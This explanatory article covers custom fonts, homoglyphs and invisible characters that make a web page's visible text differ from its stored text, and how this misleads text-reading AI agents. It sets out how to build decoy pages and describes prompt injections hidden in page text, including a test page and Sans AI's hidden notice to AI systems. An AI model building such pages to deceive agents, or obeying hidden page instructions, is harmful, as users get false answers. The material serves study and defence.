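# Custom fonts and lookalike characters that make a page's visible text differ from its underlying text

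## How text is stored, drawn and read by software

Computers store text as numbers, and a font turns those numbers into the shapes people read. On most web pages the shapes match the stored text, so people who copy a sentence from the screen get the sentence they saw. But the two can differ, because a site can supply its own font along with its text. For example, a page about a car park might store the text "Sunday parking: free" and supply a font that draws "paid" in place of "free". A driver who looks at the page would expect to pay, but a program that collects the page's text for a chatbot would get "free", and the chatbot would probably tell its user that Sunday parking costs nothing.

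A related trick replaces some of a page's letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. The page looks normal in any ordinary font, but software finds different characters from the ones a person would type. With both tricks, what a person or program reads depends on the stage at which they get the text, from the stored character codes to the pixels on the screen.

### From code point to pixels

Nearly all web text uses Unicode, a standard that gives each character a number called its code point. The Latin letter a is U+0061 (the digits are hexadecimal), and the standard has room for 1,114,112 code points. A glyph is the shape that a font draws for a character. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter that sets out the standard's principles, deliberately separates characters from glyphs. The standard covers characters, and font makers decide on shapes. This separation is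 useful in typography because an italic a and an upright a are the same letter, an Arabic letter changes its form with its position in the word, and many fonts join f and i into one shape. The chapter therefore describes a font and its rendering software as defining an "arbitrary mapping" from characters to glyphs.

That phrase describes the freedom type designers have, but the same chapter says that any rendering is expected to keep the text legible according to its intended reading. The encoding does not enforce this. The number U+0061 contains no picture of an "a", so a browser cannot use it to check what the font draws.

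Microsoft's specification for OpenType, a widely used font format, defines the cmap, a table inside the font, as a mapping from character codes to a default glyph index, which is a position in the font's list of shapes. Codes for which the font has no shape map to position 0, which holds a missing-character glyph, often an empty box. The cmap gives only the default because a font may also contain substitution rules, which replace one sequence of glyphs with another. Type designers use these rules for ligatures such as the joined fi. After any substitutions, the browser places the outlines on the line and fills in the pixels.

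On the car-park page, the browser reads the code points for f, r, e and e, and the cmap returns four ordinary glyphs. A substitution rule then replaces them with a single glyph shaped like the whole word "paid". The cmap alone could not do this, because it would have to draw the first e as i and the second as d. It can draw every stored a as a b, which is the basic example in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls a font malicious if it maps one or more codes to glyphs that deviate from the original characters. Font remapping is a more neutral name for supplying such a font, and a fairer one, because many remapped fonts have nothing to do with an attack.

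### How a page brings its own font

A site supplies a font through a rule called @font-face in its stylesheet, the code that governs a page's appearance. The rule gives the font a name and an address, and the browser downloads the file when text on the page needs it. *CSS Fonts Module Level 4*, a draft specification from the World Wide Web Consortium, prevents other pages and other programs on the device from using the font. Within the page that requested it, the font takes precedence over any installed font of the same name. A page could therefore supply its own "Arial", and the browser would use it instead of the reader's installed Arial. The site can also limit the font to chosen code points or stretches of text, so that one word is displayed as something else while the rest of the paragraph is displayed accurately.

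Custom fonts are too common to be a warning sign in themselves. The W3C said in a 2018 announcement that 70% of the top 10,000 websites used them. Some browsers run downloaded fonts through a sanitizer, but the W3C draft describes this as protection against malformed files that could crash a machine or run code on it. A remapped font can be well formed, so the sanitizer may not catch it.

The disguise works only if the custom font loads. If the download fails, the browser shows the text in another font, and the driver sees "free". One setting makes the browser draw the text in a fallback font almost at once and swap in the custom font when it loads, so the page may briefly show its stored text even when the download succeeds. A screenshot taken at that moment would also show "free".

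Remapping is also much older than AI agents. According to the W3C draft, authors in the early days of the web commonly used fonts such as Symbol to give Latin letters Greek shapes. The page looked Greek, but a screen reader, the software that speaks a page aloud for blind users, received Latin letters, and the text was hard to search or index. Badly designed icon fonts still do something similar when they draw a printer for the letter P. These uses were not meant to deceive, but they show that a gap between glyph and character affects software in ordinary use, and that web engineers have long known about it.

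### Where each reader takes its text

Software can first read a page as raw HTML, the file as the server sends it. This file contains the stored characters along with markup and comments that never appear on screen. hidde.blog's *How accessibility trees inform assistive tech* explains that the browser converts the file into a tree of objects. This tree is called the Document Object Model, or DOM, and the text in it is the DOM text. Scripts may have added to this text or changed it since the page arrived, but it still consists of code points with no font applied.

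A program inside the browser can read DOM text through properties such as textContent and innerText. According to the *Node* page on MDN, a reference site for web developers, textContent returns the text of every element, including hidden ones. The property innerText takes styling into account and omits hidden elements. MDN's *HTMLElement* page describes its result as an approximation of what a user would get by selecting and copying the text. The choice between them doesn't matter for font remapping. On the car-park page, both return the stored word, "free", and a driver could also find it by copying the sign's text into a plain text editor.

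Browsers build an accessibility tree from the DOM, according to the Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree*. The tree is a condensed version of the page that gives the role, name and state of each button, link and field. web.dev's *The Accessibility Tree* describes how most assistive technologies interact with it. The tree's text comes from the underlying characters, so if a custom font draws "free" as "paid", a screen reader says "free" while a sighted reader sees "paid".

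Text extractors reduce a page to its words, usually before a language model processes it. Many work directly on the HTML without laying out the page, so they have no reason to open the font.

Search indexing is the easiest case to misunderstand, because search engineers also speak of "rendering" a page. Google's *Understand the JavaScript SEO basics* says that a windowless version of the Chromium browser loads the page, runs its scripts and returns the rendered HTML, which Google then indexes. This kind of rendering completes the page's content, but its output is still markup and characters, so an index built from it would list the car park under "free".

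A screenshot records the pixels produced after the font has drawn the text. A vision model or an OCR program (optical character recognition, which turns an image of text into character codes) therefore has only the shapes to work from, and either would get "paid" if it read the image correctly. The OCR program outputs character codes, but it infers them from the shapes and does not use the codes in the file.

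AI agents can read a page's stored characters or an image of the page after the font has been applied. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide for site owners by Kulikowski and More, names screenshots, raw HTML and the accessibility tree as the main ways an agent views a page. It describes screenshots as slow and costly to analyse, and better as a backup when the page's structure is confusing. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) calls the accessibility tree a commonly used text format for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Agents therefore have a cost reason to use the stored characters. A text-reading agent takes in a page as HTML, DOM text or extracted text, while a screenshot-reading agent takes in an image of the rendered screen. Fonts affect an agent that works from the accessibility tree in the same way as they affect a text-reading agent.

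Many current agents use both a page's underlying structure and a picture of the page. Kulikowski and More describe agents that take a list of interactive elements from the DOM and accessibility tree, then consult a picture for layout and grouping. The agent in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) combines accessibility-tree snapshots with selective use of vision. It completed about 85% of the 53 challenges in the WebGames benchmark, compared with about 50% for earlier browser agents and 95.7% for people. But an agent that uses both sources doesn't necessarily compare their wording. If it takes text from the tree and uses the picture only to find a button, it may miss a difference between the price in the tree and the price in the picture.

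### Scrambled source, decoy source and homoglyph text

A page with a scrambled source stores gibberish that a custom font makes readable on screen. For example, if the font draws x as p, k as a, v as i and m as d, the stored letters "xkvm" appear as "paid", but a text-reading agent receives "xkvm". A site can also avoid storing ordinary letters by using Unicode's Private Use Area, a set of code points with no standard meaning that a font can draw as any shape. Microsoft recommends these code points for symbols that Unicode lacks. Text stored this way can look like plain English in the site's font, but a person would typically see a row of empty boxes if the font were missing.

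A decoy source displays one readable text and stores a different readable text. The car-park page is one example, and a shop that displays £90 and stores £10 would be another. When a scrambled source stores gibberish, a program may detect that something is wrong, and the agent will most likely fail to answer. A decoy's stored text makes sense, so an agent that reads it can answer fluently and be wrong about what the page shows.

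Homoglyph text needs no special font. A homoglyph is a character that looks the same as another but has a different code point. If the second letter of "paid" is the Cyrillic а (U+0430) instead of the Latin a (U+0061), the word looks ordinary to a person, but a simple search for "paid" will not find it. Such pairs exist because Unicode merges duplicate characters within a script but not across scripts. French, German and English share one Y, while the Latin o, the Cyrillic o and the Greek omicron have separate code points, though they are almost indistinguishable in most fonts. The Unicode Consortium says it keeps such letters separate because they belong to different scripts and many older encodings already distinguished them. Merging lookalikes can also break conversion between uppercase and lowercase. For example, one barred capital D shape serves three characters with three different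 lowercase forms. The lookalikes will remain in Unicode because the standard never removes a character or changes its code point after assigning it.

When the a in "paid" is Cyrillic, a screenshot-reading agent sees "paid", as a person does. An OCR program will normally output the Latin a because nothing in the shape suggests the Cyrillic one. A text-reading agent receives the Cyrillic code point, unless earlier software has converted lookalikes to a standard form. Experiments are needed to find out whether that agent's language model still understands the word as "paid".

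### Text that nobody sees, and prompt injection

Font remapping changes how visible words look, whereas white type on a white background or letters one pixel high add words that a person does not see. A third technique uses invisible Unicode characters, which are code points that software officially displays as nothing. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* has an example in which tag characters spell out the blog's name between two square brackets that look empty.

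All of these can carry a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. Xiong and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which an attacker alters the model's input, from indirect injection, in which the instruction is in a web page or document that the model later processes.

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) reports a small test of how text extractors handle such material. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that showed a subscription price of £52 and contained six instructions for AI assistants, including one to say that the subscription was free. The extractors dropped the instruction in an HTML comment and the one in an image's alternative text. They kept the other four: a visible note, a block with display turned off in the stylesheet, white text on white, and a one-pixel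 element. This fits the way such tools work, since an extractor that never applies the styling cannot detect what the styling hides. A tool that relied on innerText would at least have left out the undisplayed block.

Saxton asked the system the question through three routes. Each time, it gave the price as £52, listed the four surviving hidden instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. The test covered only one page and one person's home set-up, so it provides little evidence of how often such instructions succeed elsewhere.

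It also leaves the decoy source untested. Saxton's model was given the true price along with a sentence telling it to say something else, which it could recognise as an instruction. The stored text of the car-park page does not contain the word "paid". An agent that reads this text finds a plain statement that parking is free, and nothing in the text contradicts that statement or instructs the agent to misreport it.

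## What a remapped font can and cannot do

A font's cmap table maps each character to one glyph. The cmap alone therefore cannot make "free" display as "paid", even though both words have four letters, because the letter e would have to appear as both i and d. This limit makes some disguises easy and others awkward, and it also affects how much of the displayed text a program can recover from a page's stored text without the font.

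### How a font finds a glyph

A font numbers its glyphs, and the cmap turns each code point into one of these numbers. In the layout that Microsoft describes as standard for fonts limited to characters up to U+FFFF, the table groups consecutive codes into segments. All the codes in a segment normally share one offset, which the rendering software adds to the code:

glyph index = code + offset

In Microsoft's example, codes 10 to 20 have an offset of −9 and codes 30 to 90 have an offset of −18. Code 20 leads to glyph 11 and code 30 to glyph 12, so the font wastes no glyph positions on the unused codes in between. The sum of code and offset starts again from zero at 65,536, so a large positive offset can have the same effect as a negative one. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a font whose punctuation has an offset of 65,508. The exclamation mark has code 33, and the sum of 65,541 wraps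 round to glyph 5.

Suppose a font stores the shapes of its lowercase letters in alphabetical order, starting with "a" at position 68. The letters have codes 97 to 122, and adding a shared offset of −29 to a letter's code gives the position of its shape, so "a" gives 97 − 29 = 68. If someone changes the offset to −28, the code for "a" gives 69, which is the shape of "b". Every other letter also moves up by one, so a page that stores "cat" displays "dbu", although the stored text and the font's drawings haven't changed.

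Moving only one character requires an offset that no other code shares. Xiong and colleagues show this with the digit 3, which has its own segment in their font. In the toy font, the digit's code is 51, so an offset of 17 would move it to position 68 and make it look like an a. The real a would still look like an a. The format also allows a segment to take its glyph numbers from a list, so neighbouring codes can map to glyphs in any order.

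A cmap can assign any glyph in the font to a character code, but each code can have only one default glyph. Several codes can share a glyph. Microsoft describes a table format made for this purpose, which last-resort fonts use to draw one placeholder for a whole range of characters. A font file may contain several mapping tables, but according to Apple's *The 'cmap' table*, the software uses only one of them to look up ordinary characters.

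### Why "free" needs a second font

To show "free" as "paid", a font has to draw f as p, r as a, the first e as i and the second e as d. The font's cmap table maps each character to a single glyph, so it can't give the two e's different shapes. If it maps e to i, the reader sees "paii", and if it maps e to d, the reader sees "padd". The page can avoid this by using one font for "fre" and another for the final e.

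The reverse disguise is easier. A page that stores "paid" can display "free" with a single font, because p, a, i and d have different codes and a font can draw both i and d as e. In general, one font is enough if each repeated letter in the stored word is displayed as the same letter every time. Otherwise, the number of fonts needed equals the largest number of different shapes that any one stored character must take.

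*Noroboto*, a 2026 post by the legal software maker Tritium, gives a longer example. In a contract, people see "Maryland" as the state whose law applies, while the file stores "Delaware". Both names have eight letters. The stored e must appear once as a and once as d, and the stored a once as y and once as itself. No character needs more than two shapes, so two fonts would be enough. Tritium says the worst case is a new font for every replaced glyph, but expects that longer replacements could reuse many of the fonts.

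Numbers such as prices, dates and quantities may well be the easiest targets for a decoy source, because they often differ by a single digit and the altered version looks as plausible as the original. Tritium also imagines a contract in which people see a price of $2,000,000 and a language model reads $1,000,000. The font only has to display the stored 1 as a 2, and the zeros and commas stay as they are.

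For all of these disguises, the designer must mark off the chosen word, or part of it, and apply the special font only there. If the font that turns "paid" into "free" covered the whole line "Sunday parking: paid", the driver would see "Sunery frrkeng: free". Marking off the word leaves a trace in the page's code, although ordinary pages also change fonts mid-sentence for emphasis or symbols.

A longer decoy runs into these conflicts constantly, because common letters such as e and t have to appear as many different letters. Markwood, Shen and colleagues call this the one-to-many problem in *PDF Mirage*. For whole documents, they made about 84 fonts, one for each glyph, so that every character in a given font looks the same. The designer can then set each visible letter by choosing its font, whatever the stored character, so any visible text can cover any stored text with the same number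 of characters.

The other difficulty is the number of characters. A cmap returns one glyph for each code, so the stored word "free" produces four glyphs, while "closed" has six letters. But a glyph can be blank or contain two or three letters side by side, so a font can make a stored word look shorter or longer than it is. An example in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much shorter the visible text can be. A reader of a research paper sees "copyright information", which has 21 characters including the space, while text extraction yields an instruction of about 60 characters to the AI reviewer. For the two to occupy the same place, roughly two thirds of the stored characters would have to appear as blanks or fragments of letters. When a font disguises a whole document, the stored and visible word boundaries don't have to match either, because the font can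 draw a stored space as a letter.

### Letter swaps, private codes and word substitution

A publisher hiding an article from scrapers has an easier job than the car park, because the underlying text doesn't have to make sense. If each stored letter always maps to the same displayed letter, one font is enough for the whole article.

This kind of one-to-one swap can't produce most decoys, because it preserves the pattern of repeated letters. "Free" ends in a double letter and "paid" does not, so no such swap can turn one into the other. Even when a swap works for one pair of words, it would turn the rest of the sentence into nonsense.

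Private Use Area codes give the designer more freedom. Tritium built the basic version of Noroboto for Word and PDF files. It stores these codes in place of the letters and embeds a font that draws them as normal text. The font's glyphs have the same measurements as those they replace, so lines and pages break where they did before. This is useful in legal documents, where page numbers can matter. When Tritium opened a file in LibreOffice without the special font, the word processor showed Wingdings symbols.

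Private codes also leave the ordinary letters unchanged. The same font can draw both the ordinary a and a private code as an a, so a designer can scramble the underlying text of one clause in a contract and leave the rest readable. There are thousands of private codes, so each letter can have several. However, a program can easily notice long runs of these codes because normal prose hardly ever contains them.

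Glyph substitution works better when the underlying text is a decoy. A rule that displays "free" as "paid" could display it as "closed" instead, because the stored and displayed words can differ in length. The stored text remains good English, and one font can cover the whole page without special markup around the word.

This method needs a rule for every word to be changed, and any word without a rule appears as stored. The rules also have to account for neighbouring letters, or "freedom" will come out as "paiddom". Even a rule that matches only the whole word "free" would turn "feel free to ask" into "feel paid to ask" if that phrase appeared in the same font. However, the method is harder for someone inspecting the font to detect. The letters f, r and e all look normal when drawn one at a time, so a test that draws each character once would not reveal the change.

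### How hard a letter swap is to solve

The one-to-one letter swap is a simple substitution cipher. The stored text is the coded message, and the key is the list that pairs each stored letter with its displayed one. Storing e as a private code with no meaning, rather than as a k, doesn't make the cipher harder to solve, because a solver looks at which symbols repeat and where.

The number of keys is a poor guide to how hard it is to find the right one. With 26 letters there are 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, and Shannon calculated in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that a machine trying one every microsecond would need trillions of years. But English is so predictable that almost every wrong key turns a message of reasonable length into nonsense, so a solver can rule that key out.

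Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, a set of lecture notes, turns this observation into an estimate. The number of keys corresponds to log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits. A letter chosen at random from 26 would carry about 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because the letters around it make it partly guessable. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy. Among all strings of n letters, a fraction of about 2^(−3.2n) reads as English, so the number of keys that produce readable text is roughly

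26! × 2^(−3.2n) = 2^(88.4 − 3.2n)

This number falls to one when n is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. Cryptographers call this length the unicity distance. Coded text shorter than this may fit several different readable messages, while longer text normally fits only one.

The derivation is rough because it assumes that all meaningful texts of a given length are equally likely, which is false for short ones, and that the message uses the whole key. *Information Theory* (2005), a set of course notes, corrects the second assumption. A message of 30 letters contains only about 14 different letters, so the rest of the key has no effect on it, and the estimate drops to about 22 letters even with a slightly lower figure for redundancy. Shannon reached about 27 by another method and reported that experiments put the true value between 20 and 30. All these estimates exceed the 17 letters in "Sunday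 parking: paid", so a scrambled version of the sign alone might have more than one solution. Adding a sentence about opening hours would probably leave only one.

A scrambled web page is usually easier to decipher than Shannon's figure for redundancy suggests. The figure leaves out the spaces between words, but a page that scrambles only its letters keeps them, so the solver can look for one-letter words and guess which words are "the". The subject of the page also suggests likely words, and a correct guess reveals several letters of the key at once.

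When there is enough text for this cipher to have a unique solution, a practical way to find it has long been known. The solver counts how often each symbol appears and compares the result with normal English, where e is the most common letter. In Shannon's example of a 200-letter message, this count alone cuts the uncertainty about the key from 26 decimal digits to about 14. The solver can then test one letter at a time, because a wrong guess soon produces impossible words. A one-to-one font is therefore a poor defence against a capable language model, and ChatGPT 5.5 solved an early version of Noroboto as a substitution cipher.

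The calculation applies to continuous scrambled text, and a single scrambled clause in a readable contract may be too short for it. In one Noroboto example, Tritium hid the fact that a confidentiality duty extends to "successors and assigns", a phrase of 20 letters. A one-to-one swap would preserve the phrase's unusual letter pattern, with four s's and a double c in the first word, and a solver who knows legal English might recognise it. But the surrounding text reads normally, so a text-reading agent may have no reason to try decoding the phrase.

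### Several codes per letter, and the key inside the font

Tritium responded to ChatGPT's solution by giving each letter four codes and choosing among them at random to flatten the letter counts. If e makes up about 12% of English text, each of its four codes makes up about 3%, and the solver can no longer pick out e as the most common symbol. The double letter in "free" may disappear too, because the two e's will usually have different codes.

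The number of keys also grows. There are about 2⁴³² ways to divide 104 codes among 26 letters with four codes each. Dividing 432 by the same 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter gives about 135 letters, so the text needed for a unique solution increases from a sentence to a short paragraph. This increase is small compared with the growth in the number of keys, and most articles are far longer than 135 letters.

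The Zodiac killer's coded messages to Californian newspapers give some idea of the work involved in decoding a remapped font. In *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher*, von zur Gathen analyses a message of 340 symbols in which 63 different symbols stand for 26 letters. This substitution has about 296 bits of key, and he estimates that a unique solution needs at least 80 symbols. The message took 51 years to solve, but the killer had also rearranged the order of the letters. An earlier message also used several symbols per letter but kept the letters in order, and a teacher and his wife solved it within a week. The earlier message is the closer comparison because a remapped font leaves the stored characters in reading order.

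A site can also change the mapping each time someone requests a page. *Prevention of Web Scraping and Copy and Paste of Content* (Wei, 2024), a patent application, describes a system that retrieves or generates obfuscated fonts in response to each request. A scraper then has to work out a new mapping for every page, which means thousands of mappings for a large site. Changing the mapping does not protect any single page, however, because each page probably contains enough text to work out its own mapping.

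Fresh random choices can even weaken the scheme. Suppose the site keeps the same four codes for each letter but picks among them again at each visit. Someone with two copies of the same article can line them up, and wherever the codes differ, both must stand for the same letter. Enough of these pairs would reduce the cipher to a one-to-one swap.

The more basic problem for the designer is that the font contains the key. Shannon assumes that the sender gives the key to the intended reader by a route that an enemy can't intercept. A web page has no such route, because every browser needs the font to show the page, and a scraper can download it too. Shannon describes a system with only one possible key as having no secrecy, because the codebreaker has the same information as the reader, as a scraper does once it has the font.

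Designers can make the font harder to interpret. ChatGPT 5.5 found a second way to decode the early Noroboto because Tritium had left the original glyph names in the file, which revealed the letter each glyph showed. Tritium then removed the names. It also drew the four versions of each letter slightly differently, so that a program could not match them by comparing outlines. Such changes can only go so far, because people must still recognise every letter, and OCR programs can usually recognise the same shapes. The notes in *Obfuscated PDF* describe the technique as a useful deterrent to casual copying but do not advocate it for any particular situation, and they acknowledge that anyone can retype the text or use OCR.

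The strength of the cipher matters only when a reader has the stored characters but neither the font nor the rendered page. Many text-reading agents are in this position because they receive only extracted text.

A decoy source doesn't depend on this kind of strength. It belongs with what Shannon calls "concealment systems", in which the enemy does not know that a message exists, and which he sets aside as mainly a psychological problem. Even a suspicious agent would find no clue in the text, because a suitable font could show "free" as any word. The agent would have to examine the font or look at the screen.

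### What each reader would be expected to believe

The table below gives predictions based on these mechanisms, not experimental results. In every row, the rendered page shows Sunday parking as paid. The predictions assume that the custom font loads, that OCR or the vision model reads the image correctly, and that each agent relies on one source without checking it against another. "Person" means someone who reads the screen by sight. For a blind person who uses a screen reader, the text-reading column is the better guide.

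The homoglyph row is the least certain. The Eclectic Light Company's *The revenge of Unicode* (2024) shows a passage in lookalike characters that people read easily but ordinary text searches miss. Some searches can apparently now match text that is lightly disguised in this way. A language model may still recognise "paid" from the other three letters and the surrounding sentence.

Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) provide further support for the contrast between the two agents in the font rows. They found that remapped PDFs misled most of the text-extraction systems they tested, while OCR-based systems held up.

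**Predicted beliefs about a page that displays "Sunday parking: paid"**

| Construction | Person | Text-reading agent | Screenshot-reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled source: stores "xkvm", displays "paid" | Parking is paid | Forms no reliable belief and may report unreadable text or guess; could work out "paid" if the page has enough text in a one-to-one swap | Parking is paid |
| Decoy source: stores "free", displays "paid" | Parking is paid | Parking is free, with no sign in the text of a problem | Parking is paid |
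| Homoglyph text: stores "paid" with a Cyrillic а | Parking is paid | Probably that parking is paid, if the model recognises the altered word; an exact search for "paid" finds nothing | Parking is paid |

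## Fonts observed in use: scraping defences and phishing pages

Publishers have used remapped fonts to keep scrapers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, from collecting usable text. Phishers have used them to keep security software from recognising fake login pages. Both need the page to look normal to a person, the publisher so that visitors can read the true text and the phisher so that they will type in a password.

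### Scrambled numbers and an early warning

Several large Chinese sites used such fonts years before people sent AI agents to read web pages, mostly to protect figures from scrapers. Maoyan, a film site, scrambled ratings and box-office takings, the classifieds site 58.com scrambled rents, and the fiction platform Qidian scrambled word counts. Dianping, a restaurant review site, also scrambled some of the Chinese characters in addresses and reviews. Most public accounts of these fonts are tutorials by programmers who scraped the sites. By those accounts, Maoyan and 58.com changed the mapping each time a page loaded, so a decoding table from one visit did not work on the next.

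This defence works better for numbers than for prose. A solver can break a scrambled article because English is predictable, but a rating of 8.7 is about as plausible as one of 7.8. Ten digits can stand for one another in 10! (about 3.6 million) ways, and a handful of scrambled prices would rule out few of them. Scrapers therefore used the font files to decode the digits. A programmer would identify the ten shapes by eye once, then have a program match the outlines in each new font file against that set. When Maoyan varied the outlines slightly from file to file, programmers looked for the closest match instead of an exact one. Others rendered the digits as images and ran OCR on them.

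The tutorials show that a determined person could recover the data, but not how many people gave up, because people who fail to scrape a site rarely write tutorials about it. The sites' operators may have been satisfied with making copying slower and more expensive.

In a message to a W3C mailing list on privacy, Doty (2015) reviewed a site that scrambled text through a web form and supplied a font to make it readable. Doty liked exploring new kinds of obfuscation but worried that this one might give a false sense of security. A bot could put the alphabet through the site's form and read off the substitutions, or download the font and use OCR. It could also break the cipher from the text alone, which Doty guessed would take about 50 characters, more than Shannon's range of 20 to 30 letters.

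### ShieldFont's decoy words

ShieldFont, a free web font released in July 2026, works on whole words instead of using a letter cipher. The Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio made it with Playtype, a type foundry in Copenhagen. Their software replaces some words in a page's stored text with decoys, and the font's glyph substitution rules draw the original words on screen. In an example from Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense*, people read that a knight rode his horse into battle, while a scraper collects text saying he rode his engine.

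The studio's founders, Isaque Seneda and Gabriel Abrucio, say in Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* that they wanted an opt-out that would enforce itself, because crawlers were routinely ignoring robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask them to stay away. They object to "the idea that publishing is the same as consenting", but say the project isn't anti-AI.

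The decoys have to sound like English because AI companies run scraped pages through filters that discard gibberish. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* explains that the studio sorted its vocabulary into about 250 pools, so that a plural noun replaces a plural noun and a past-tense verb replaces a past-tense verb. About a quarter of the words in a block change. ShieldFont's *Live demo* is a fictional blog post about giving up writing in public, and its stored text includes the phrase "why I beefed microwaving that". Every word has the right grammatical form, but a person would see at once that the phrase is wrong, and a capable language model would probably detect it too.

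The makers' own tests support the same conclusion. The makers ran shielded passages through FineWeb-Edu, a quality filter behind a large public training dataset. TechSpot reports that about one in ten of the passages that had passed before shielding still passed afterwards. That result may suit writers who want to keep their work out of training data, but it would disappoint anyone hoping to contaminate the data.

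Creative Bloq also reports the makers' finding that 55.8% of shielded passages no longer made the same factual claim as the original. Of every 1,000 passages that passed the filter before shielding, about 100 would still pass afterwards. If the 55.8% rate also applied to those, about 56 would carry a changed claim. The real number may be lower, because the passages with the mildest changes are probably the most likely to pass. According to Fstoppers, Seneda and Abrucio say on GitHub that they don't claim shielded text gets through filters easily or damages a model trained on it.

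Training crawlers are the intended target, but an assistant asked to summarise the article would get the same stored text and may have no quality filter. By the makers' figure, an assistant that read only the stored text would find a claim the author did not make in slightly more than half of the passages. Unlike the car-park page, the demo also stores a plain English notice asking anyone with a screen reader, custom font or translator to uncover the text before reading. An agent that took the notice seriously would have a reason to look at the screen.

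Like every scheme that sends the font to the reader, ShieldFont can be decoded from the font file. Its makers extracted the substitution table from their own file and recovered every word pair correctly. The demo lists three standard mappings, and the software picks one for each block based on its content. Someone who extracted all three could presumably decode any site that uses the standard release. A site can avoid this by building a font with a private mapping.

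A scraper could probably find out cheaply whether a site uses ShieldFont, and the demo shows what a crawler could match on, although Creative Bloq also repeats the argument that a scraper can't know this in advance. The designers seem to regard OCR as the main limit on what they can achieve. They explain in the notes to the demo's settings that they don't make the real words harder to unlock because a crawler will use OCR once unlocking costs more. Their stated goal is to make scraping too expensive to be worthwhile. The tests used public filters and scraping pipelines, so they can't show whether ShieldFont makes scraping too expensive for any company's private crawler.

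### Inside Sans AI

Sans AI, which appeared in December 2026, again relies on scrambled source text. *Sans AI is a font readable by humans but not by AI* (Bledsoe, 2026) lists its makers as the advertising agency TBWA\Melbourne, RMIT University and the Australian Writers' Guild. A writer highlights text in Chrome, scrambles it with an extension and publishes the result. A converter does the same for whole PDFs, such as screenplays. *New 'Machine Resistant' Font Can't Be Read By AI* (Gach, 2026) quotes RMIT's explanation that each character becomes a random code, which only the document's own copy of the font can turn back into the right shape. The makers are targeting bots that passively collect text on a mass scale, and they accept that a screenshot would defeat the method.

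MacWright (2026), in *Sans AI*, examined the extension's output and found that its "Social" option uses no font, which makes sense because people generally can't supply their own fonts on a social network. The option stores each word backwards, after a control character that makes the browser draw it from right to left, so a post that contains ",yakO" displays "Okay,". The extension also swaps some Latin letters for Cyrillic lookalikes, and MacWright's sample has invisible characters scattered between the letters.

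Any one of these changes would make a simple search for "Okay" fail. But the changes don't depend on a secret key, so a program could undo them in everyone's posts by deleting the invisible characters, reversing the marked words and converting the lookalikes. MacWright thinks the tricks "probably mildly confuse scrapers". Whether they confuse a language model depends partly on how it handles lookalikes, which researchers have tested separately.

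The "Web" option does use a font, which the extension embeds in the page's code. It stores the text as Private Use Area codes and reverses the words here too. MacWright saw no relationship at first glance between a letter and its code, which fits RMIT's description of the codes as random. However, each letter keeps the same code throughout the sample. The test sentence was "Okay, so how does this thing work? Let's find out." The o in "so" has the same code as the o in "how", "does" and "work", and the other repeated letters are also consistent. Once a program has put the letters back in order, it still has to undo a one-to-one letter substitution.

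That sentence has 37 letters, which is past the unicity distance of about 28, although separate codes for capitals raise that threshold a little. A screenplay has tens of thousands of letters, so RMIT's statement that only the document's font can restore the text looks too strong. Someone running a bulk scraper may well not bother to solve the cipher, and if they discard the page instead, the writer has what they wanted.

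The web version also contains a plain-English notice to AI systems, in a block one pixel high that people don't see. The notice states that the author has withheld consent, and includes requests not to read or reproduce the text and to inform the user. This is a prompt injection, although its purpose is to protect the author's work. It may also help a reader the author wants to exclude, because a text-reading agent that would otherwise have received only meaningless codes learns from the notice that the page has a real text and which tool scrambled it.

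MacWright describes Sans AI as mostly marketing bluster and compares it with Sans Forgetica, a font that RMIT publicised in 2018 and said would help people remember what they read. Later research found no such benefit, and the correction received less press coverage than the original claim. That history is a reason to wait for independent tests of Sans AI, but it is not evidence about how well the font works.

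In The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026), a blind blogger gave Anthropic's model Claude a one-page PDF that Sans AI had scrambled. Plain text extraction produced nothing. Claude then read all nine paragraphs word for word from an image of the page. One document can't give a success rate, but the model and the file were the same both times, so the difference came from reading an image instead of extracting text. The empty result also made the extraction failure obvious, whereas ShieldFont's decoys would have been extracted as sentences.

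### What readers lose

A browser's find, copy and translate functions use the same stored characters as a scraper, so a font that spoils the text for scrapers also spoils it for these functions. On the ShieldFont page about the knight, a search for "horse" would find nothing, and a search for "engine" would highlight a word that looks like "horse". The browser's translation would be of the decoys, and the font's rules for English words could not restore the originals. ShieldFont has a setting that puts a notice on the clipboard when someone copies protected text. Without this setting, a person would paste the decoys and might unknowingly misquote the author.

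Search engines also index the stored characters. Fstoppers warns that ShieldFont can hurt a site's search ranking, which is plausible because a shielded article about horses would store fewer mentions of horses. Nobody in these reports has measured the loss. It would probably be greater with Sans AI's web mode, which leaves no ordinary words to index except the hidden notice. According to The Inclusive Lens, RMIT warns users that scrambling may affect copying, searching and automatic translation, but the warning doesn't mention screen readers.

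Blind readers lose the most. The Inclusive Lens opened the Sans AI PDF with VoiceOver, the screen reader on Apple computers. In two of Apple's own viewers the blogger heard "content is empty", and in Chrome VoiceOver read no text. VoiceOver's image recognition, new in the latest version of macOS, produced a three-sentence summary that changed with every scan. The blogger objects to OCR as a fallback because it loses headings, links and reading order, and because the image recognition needs recent equipment. Relying on OCR would also make blind people depend on the technology that the font is meant to exclude.

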